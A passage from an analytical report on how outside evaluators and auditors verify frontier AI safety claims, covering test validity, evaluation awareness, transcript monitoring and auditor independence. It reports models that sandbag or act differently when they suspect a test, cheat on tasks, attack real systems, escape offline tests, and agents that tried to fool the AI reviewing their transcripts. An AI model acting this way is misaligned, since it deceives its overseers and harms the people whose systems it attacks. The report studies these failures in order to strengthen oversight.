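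| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Whether anyone could have tampered with the training |

If safety required all eight claims to be true, and a checker was 95 percent confident of each one independently, the checker could be only about 66 percent confident of the whole. Anthropic's argument is less fragile because the safeguards should still work if a model turns out to be misaligned. However, the claims can also fail together, because a model that could hide its abilities from testers might also be able to hide its actions from monitors.

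Tests can help check most of these claims but cannot settle the seventh, which is about what nobody thought to test. The seventh claim illustrates Cotra's complaint that companies rarely make claims a verifier could clearly confirm or refute.

### When a test result counts as evidence

Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that safety tests are experiments, and that readers should ask what the testers measured and what claims that supports. In one of her examples, from biology, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it. But cells would also contain less if they were breaking the protein down faster. Similarly, a model might score well on an honesty test because it is honest, or because its training included similar questions.

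A test is valid for a claim if it measures what the claim is about. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* therefore establishes exactly what someone is claiming about a system before looking at the test. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) found weaknesses in both of the usual approaches: fixed sets of questions often have validity problems, and case-by-case investigations rarely scale. A central agency that wanted to compare companies would find fixed questions convenient. Embedded evaluators can do the case-by-case work, but each company might need its own team.

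Other people should also be able to repeat the test. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their research models had broken into other organisations' systems, nobody outside the labs could reproduce or verify what had happened, as Holz pointed out in *Who checks what AI can do?* In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a practitioner said that an outside auditor can rarely run a repeatable test unless the company has already built the infrastructure for it. Otherwise the auditor has to attack the system informally, or test small parts of it and guess how safe the whole is.

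Even with good infrastructure, an AI agent may behave differently each time it attempts a task. If it did something dangerous in one run out of 200, an evaluator who ran the test 50 times would have only a 22 percent chance of seeing it. A second evaluator could honestly get a different result. Publishing the number of runs would help readers tell a real disagreement from chance.

Finally, the test should represent real use. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without doing anything dangerous. The evaluator can then be 95 percent confident that the true rate of dangerous acts is below about 0.3 percent. If a company's agents carried out a million tasks a month, that would still allow up to about 3,000 dangerous acts a month. The calculation assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the real ones, which is hard to arrange for agents. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*,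 Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) concluded that many existing practices are ill-suited to systems that act on their own over time and pursue open-ended goals. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) similarly criticise static benchmarks and short-term tests, and call for continuing evaluation instead.

### Models that suspect a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that someone is testing it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could use this awareness to appear harmless in tests and then behave differently in real use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two possible results. A company might release a model with too few safeguards because the model deliberately underperformed on a test of dangerous abilities, or give a model too much autonomy because the model hid its tendency to misbehave.

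Suppose a checker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. Safe models pass a certain test 99 percent of the time, and dangerous ones pass 20 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2 percent. But if dangerous models recognise the test and pass as often as safe ones, the chance stays at 10 percent.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that tests before release suggest a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. Anthropic has measured how often its Claude Mythos 5.2 model acts on a suspicion that it is being tested. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge looked for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. They found this in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three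 earlier Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model could suspect a test every time and still behave exactly as it would in real use.

OpenAI tried to measure the effect directly. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Naming an objective for the test shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether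 the objective was right or wrong.

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, a sibling of Mythos 5.2, suggests the opposite problem. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the older Fable 5.1 from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative because the work took a couple of days and peralice chose the line after it had produced the most telling change in earlier tests.

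The two findings may be compatible. The line about agent behaviour gave Fable 5.2 a rough description of what the benchmark measured, which is closer to naming an objective than to announcing a test. But OpenAI's tests made its models look worse than they were, whereas a test that Fable 5.2 recognised might make it look better than it is. A checker therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

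Any checker, whether a government institute or a private auditor, would get the same misleading result from a test that the model recognised, and publishing the score would mislead more people. Adding auditors helps only if some of them use methods that the model doesn't recognise.

Bad behaviour in a test is much stronger evidence of misalignment than good behaviour is of alignment. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during a UK government test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment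 even when the model believes the situation is simulated.

### Better evidence than a test score

Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit research lab Transluce, replies that random samples of past use cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and a checker could use logs to learn whether the tests were realistic and use tests to explore situations that have not yet occurred. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company already combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits.

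Embedded evaluators may have an advantage here. In August, Transluce found that models changed their behaviour slightly depending on who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. This would distort a test of how a model treats the public. But the claim that a model is safe to use internally depends on how it behaves towards employees, which an evaluator with an ordinary employee account could observe.

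Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals as well, which could reveal awareness that a model does not express in words. Steinhardt says that older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones do not.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's trial of testing inside a cryptographically secure environment. The environment hides the questions from the developer, but the model still sees them and could guess that they are part of a test.

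A checker could also examine the company's tests rather than run new ones. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). They will see models' raw reasoning, documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments, and many transcripts from training and testing. This comes close to assessing the quality of OpenAI's evidence.

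But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. It can give its complete findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore learn how well the tests work on released models, but will have to infer whether they also work on the internal models, for which internal safety matters most.

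### Staff, money and time

Judging evidence like this takes skilled people, and evaluators have far fewer resources than the companies they check. In August 2026, METR announced that it had secured around $71 million in commitments over six months. That was much more than it had hoped for the previous autumn, when its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. But a company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would spend $71 million in about eight days.

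Public institutes started with modest budgets too. Britain gave the predecessor of its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and in 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute that became CAISI. The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers, but Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reports that the office lacks the capacity to enforce safety standards on AI manipulation. Founders Pledge was raising money for one of the private nonprofits that have been helping the office, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. Taylor uses the term "verification asymmetry" for the general problem that the capacity to check AI is not keeping up with its rapidly growing capabilities.

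More money may not solve the shortage of people. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Even if such offers were rare, one would exceed everything METR raised in those six months. No civil service could match it, so public bodies have to attract people who care about the work or want government experience. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands. METR's study of Anthropic had two and a half full-time staff, too few to meet that standard, although they still found a great deal.

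Evaluators also depend on companies for computing power. AI companies have given METR free access to models, and OpenAI will pay for the computing in Transluce's pilot. A company could therefore limit how many tests an evaluator ran without refusing a request for information. A public agency with its own data centre could avoid that limit for models it could run there, but the company would have to hand over the weights.

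Evaluators are also short of time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which makes their tests less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. If a realistic task takes an agent three days, that allows about three rounds of testing, each designed using the results of the last. Running hundreds of copies at once would give the evaluator more results per round, but would not make time for more rounds.

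Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. An evaluator with a fixed staff and budget could therefore establish less about each new model.

### Whether to pool the experts

A shortage of experts is a good reason to put them in one organisation. If checking a frontier developer took 12 specialisms and only 60 people were qualified, five in each, then five organisations could each have one person per specialism. A single resignation would leave one of them unable to check part of a company. An organisation with all 60 would still have four people in that specialism, and they could also check one another's work.

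An incident at the UK AI Security Institute shows the risk of relying on one organisation. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. It reported the incident in August and could resume most of its work only around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026). Pausing was responsible, but if the institute had been the only body able to run such tests, nobody would have run them for weeks while developers carried on building models.

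However, distributing verification gives more organisations access to developers' secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A large public body could probably afford stronger security than several small nonprofits, though it would also hold more secrets worth stealing.

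Separate organisations can share methods without merging. NAAIMES (2026), a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, publishes good practice for third-party evaluators. Sharing methods spreads knowledge at little expense and makes results easier to compare, but members that adopted the same test would also share its flaws.

It therefore makes most sense to pool expensive resources, such as secure facilities and specialists in biological weapons, and to have several teams design the tests. A model may learn to recognise one team's style of test, and another team's tests could reveal that. The teams would not be fully independent, because some specialists would work for more than one of them.

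### Reading the evidence with AI

AI tools could let a small organisation examine far more material than its staff could read. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's terms, they would increase the number of units that a headquarters can handle. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real systems. A first scan looked for signs such as web addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes per transcript, one person working full time would have needed more than 400 years to read the flagged ones.

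That search followed an incomplete one in July, when Anthropic used AI agents to find tests in which Claude might have had internet access and scanned the resulting 141,000 transcripts. The agents missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering files for METR, so METR's request helped to expose the mistake before METR had analysed anything. The later, larger search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

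Claude was also reviewing the behaviour of Claude models. A model might overlook the same things as the model it is reviewing, or excuse the same behaviour. The model under review might also try to deceive it, as when the agents at OpenAI tried to work out how to fool the AI that would check their transcripts. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Such a review can point out errors that people then confirm, but relying on its approval would be circular.

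An outside checker could reduce this dependence by using models from different developers and having people examine the cases where the models disagree. It could also run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers, where no developer could alter it. However, such a model may be less capable than the one it is reviewing.

Checkers should also measure how much the tools miss, for example by planting known violations among the transcripts. If the AI reviewer found 90 out of 100, it would probably miss about a tenth of other violations of that kind. This test gives little information about kinds of violation that nobody has imagined, so people should also read a random sample of the transcripts the tools cleared.

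Random samples can also miss rare violations. In Anthropic's search, the first scan set aside about 472 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed. If people read 3,000 of those at random and found no violations, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent contained one. That would still allow for violations in up to about 472,000 transcripts.

A checker can detect some violations without relying on an AI reader. An agent that reaches the internet leaves a record in the network's traffic logs, and an auditor could compare those logs with a list of tests that should have been offline. This comparison might have revealed the transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed. It would not expose an agent that deliberately did poor safety research, because the only trace would be in the quality of the work.

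## Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the checkers

An auditor might compare a company's traffic logs with its list of offline tests and find that an AI agent had escaped from one, but the auditor would still have to report it. If the company had chosen the auditor and could hire a different one next year, an honest report might lose the auditor a client. A government inspector would not risk losing a client, but the inspector's superiors might not want to embarrass a company with allies in the White House. Even a frank report would achieve little if nobody had to respond to it.

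### Dependent auditors and captured regulators

Auditors who depend on the firms they examine can make an audit useless without lying, by accepting a doubtful explanation or leaving an awkward question for next year. Each auditor has more to lose by being strict when more auditors are competing for the same few clients.

A single regulator avoids that competition but can fail in other ways. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, because a firm cares far more about the rules it must follow than any member of the public does. A regulator also depends on the firms for information, and its staff may hope to work for them later.

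Politicians can steer a regulator too. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the FTC is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary renamed it and gave it a new remit in June 2025. A company with the White House's support might not need to persuade the inspectors, though none of this shows that either body has treated an AI company unfairly.

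### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required many of its more polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules look strict on paper, since an audit firm can serve a plant for at most three years in a row and the board can strike off an auditor who files false reports.

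*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found signs that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but measuring everything at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000.

The economists worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

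- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

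Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants that were still hiring their own auditors. At those plants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely put a pollutant within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for particles in boiler smoke, where auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the limit and the colleges found 59 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

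The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants it was assigned than at plants that hired it. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves it. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what plants did mainly where a serious penalty was likely. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded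 the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50 percent.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The changes also depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for example, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and still taken a bribe.

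The experiment supports centralising the appointment and payment of auditors while leaving the inspections to many separate firms. Hayek's argument is a weak objection to this arrangement, because assigning auditors by lot requires almost no knowledge of what they will inspect. A lottery also limits favouritism by officials, although someone still decides which auditors qualify for it. The scheme did need a willing regulator. 3ie helped fund the research, and its *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the board approved the changes and took part in the study team.

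### From hundreds of plants to a few AI companies

In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited the plants in the study, whereas frontier AI has about five developers and a handful of organisations able to examine them. Assigning auditors by lottery would still remove the reward for leniency, even with only three auditors, because a company could not choose the lenient one. But every auditor would expect to examine every company again within a few years, and an evaluator might hope for a job at one of them. Paying auditors a flat fee from a central pool would not stop the prospect of a job from influencing them. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they have supervised, and AI evaluators could accept a similar restriction.

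Changing auditors every year would also waste much of what they had learned, since each new team would have to spend weeks finding out how a company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a long time to learn a client's affairs. Longer assignments also give auditor and client more time to become friends, so the length of a term is a compromise.

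The repeat readings would be the hardest part to copy. An engineering college could sample the same chimney ten days later, but no instrument measures whether a model is safe to use internally. A second team could redo a random fifth of an auditor's checkable work, such as test scores, survey counts and samples of the compute logs. For matters of judgement, the second team could write its own assessment before reading the first. Paying auditors by how closely the two assessments matched would be a mistake, because each team would then do best by giving the answer it expected from the other.

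Another advantage of the colleges was that they never competed with the auditors they were checking. Frontier AI may have too few experts to keep the two groups separate. Duflo and colleagues warn that even in Gujarat, the people repeating the readings might have started colluding with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer than two years.

Reform could also help less in AI than it did in Gujarat. Gujarat's auditors were apparently inventing figures on a large scale, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do this. The more likely problem is that an evaluator gives a company the benefit of the doubt, which the experiment did not measure.

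Money should not be an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that auditing five developers at AAL-2 would cost $5 million a year or more, which a compulsory levy on the companies could cover. The researchers in Gujarat paid for the pool with funds they had raised, so their experiment did not test a levy. However, industry money is less of a threat to the checkers' independence when no company can withhold its share. The same applies to the standards body that Hassabis proposed, if membership is compulsory.

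In each year of the experiment, roughly 30 percent of the plants filed no audit, even though the board could close them for it. This share did not differ significantly between the two sets of rules. Improving the auditors does not help when a company refuses to be audited.

### Rating agencies, Boeing and bank examiners

Credit-rating agencies before 2008 had the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. Banks that bundled mortgages into bonds paid the agencies to grade the bonds, and could go to a rival if they disliked the grade. According to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's graded triple-A in 2006 later lost that grade. The downgrades don't prove bias, since few people foresaw how far house prices would fall.

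Duflo and colleagues cite more direct evidence from one credit rating agency, where the team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the team that dealt with the business side. The gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades, so some of the agency's own staff knew more than its ratings conveyed. With only three large agencies, the market was about as concentrated as AI auditing is now. Each agency therefore had a valuable reputation to protect, but that was not enough to keep ratings accurate. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to new securities, but the final law ordered a study instead, and the proposal was never adopted.

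Aviation, the model for Amodei's June proposal, has had both kinds of failure. The FAA lets some of Boeing's own employees certify parts of its aircraft on the government's behalf. These employees used to be appointed by the FAA and report to it, but under a later system Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. A House of Representatives committee investigated after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded saw potential for undue pressure. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each person Boeing selected.

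A regulated firm can pay for its own supervision without controlling it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, for example, pays its examiners from fees it charges those banks. Some examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but the banks cannot choose or dismiss them.

Until 2011, though, a lender could switch to another federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, by changing its legal form. That office was also funded by fees. The mortgage lender Countrywide made this switch in 2007, and Congress later abolished the office. Examiners who stay at one bank can also become too deferential to it. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks and were slow to press their concerns.

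| Checker | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, usual rules | The plant | The plant | The plant, by hiring someone else |
| Gujarat auditors, experiment | A lottery | A central pool | The regulator, by striking off the auditor |
| Rating agencies before 2008 | The issuer of the bond | The issuer | The issuer, by going to a rival |
| Authorised Boeing employees | Boeing, now with FAA approval | Boeing | Boeing, as employer, or the FAA |
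| Resident bank examiners | The supervisor | The supervisor, largely from compulsory fees | The supervisor |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Either side |

### Whether METR is independent of Anthropic

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors and named METR as an example. Within days, Gyges replied that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

Part of the evidence came from METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would have to turn down the audit. METR had only about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic had thousands. Anthropic could also remove METR whenever it liked, so METR's staff would know not to push too hard.

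Gyges also objects to METR's financial ties. METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, which is worth a great deal of money. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, the former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

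METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include charitable foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It acknowledges that it gets free use of models, and promises to disclose in its assessments any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. Barnes, who heads METR, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it refuses payment from the labs for evaluations so that it can stay independent, but has to compete with them for staff.

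Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as in more established industries. Relying on donations also has a drawback, because donors who worry about AI may be more willing to fund an organisation that finds something alarming. A central pool of funding would avoid dependence on either developers or donors.

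METR might also reject the role that Gyges says it cannot fill. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability", and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was a set of informal pilots. The criticism therefore applies more to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors than to METR's account of itself. Karpf (2026) makes the same criticism of the comparison in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. The government requires banks to accept supervisors on site, and those supervisors can call on heavy fines. He thinks embedded evaluators would more closely resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

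Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that, or $80,000, would eventually apply for one. The fifth is his illustration, not what METR pays, but any large gap would create the same temptation.

METR partly meets the standard for independence in Anthropic's own June framework. It takes no cash from Anthropic, so it complies with the framework's ban on financial ties unless free model use counts as one. But Anthropic itself chose METR, whereas the framework would limit a developer's choice of evaluator. The framework's test covers financial ties, so it would not detect the friendships that Gyges considers the most serious problem.

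METR's conduct is evidence against simple capture. It said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the August report understated how fast research was accelerating. When METR revised its review of the February report in May, it published both versions with an appendix on the differences, which makes it harder for a company to soften a review unnoticed. However, readers cannot see any problems that METR let pass.

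In Gujarat the researchers measured bias by repeating the auditors' readings, so they did not have to infer it from who knew whom. Someone other than Anthropic could appoint a second team to redo a random selection of METR's work. If the two teams' results agreed, METR's social ties would matter much less. The Gujarat auditors became far more accurate when the rules changed, although they presumably had friends in local industry too.

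Gyges's point about revocable access is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end the arrangement however much integrity METR has. Doing so would bring Anthropic bad publicity, but only if people learned why METR had left. When an American listed company dismisses its financial auditor, it must announce the dismissal within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. Anthropic is now a listed company, but the rule does not cover its safety evaluators. Extending the rule to them would be a modest change, and would discourage companies from dismissing evaluators over what they find.

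Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that, by OpenAI's account, outside testers could publish freely about released models they had tested independently, but needed the company's approval to publish findings from before release. OpenAI therefore had the most control over publication when a warning could still have delayed the launch. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and did not always make clear who had authority to decide.

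### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines what happened after outside evaluators reported a problem. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They then selected the adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might count as a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks, and looked for public evidence that the company or a government had responded.

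| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, no specific and proportionate public response by the company | 154 (86 percent) |
| Of the 211, some documented effect on policy | 40 |
| Of the 211, binding action | 1 |

The study counted a response only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. If a company quietly fixed the problem, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, the finding would still be among the 86 percent. The true share of ignored findings is probably lower, perhaps much lower. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether companies respond better to their own staff, or whether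 evaluators with more independence get better results.

But a quiet fix is little help to anyone outside the company. A hospital that had read about a flaw in a model would not know whether it was still there, and the evaluator could not test the repair. The objection that fixes may go unpublished applies less to binding action, because governments usually publish binding decisions. Only one of the 211 findings led to such a decision. By comparison, the pollution board's records for plants in the Gujarat study link 8,627 inspections to 4,269 letters, citations, closure notices and other actions. The White House accord contains no penalties and attaches no such consequences to auditors' findings.

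Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, which need not include the power to block a model. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the transport secretary must answer them in writing within 90 days.

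A similar duty would require AI developers to accept or reject each serious finding and give a reason. Details that could help an attacker would be kept from the public. Someone would then have to check the repairs. METR had not checked OpenAI's fixes to its monitoring system when it reported them.
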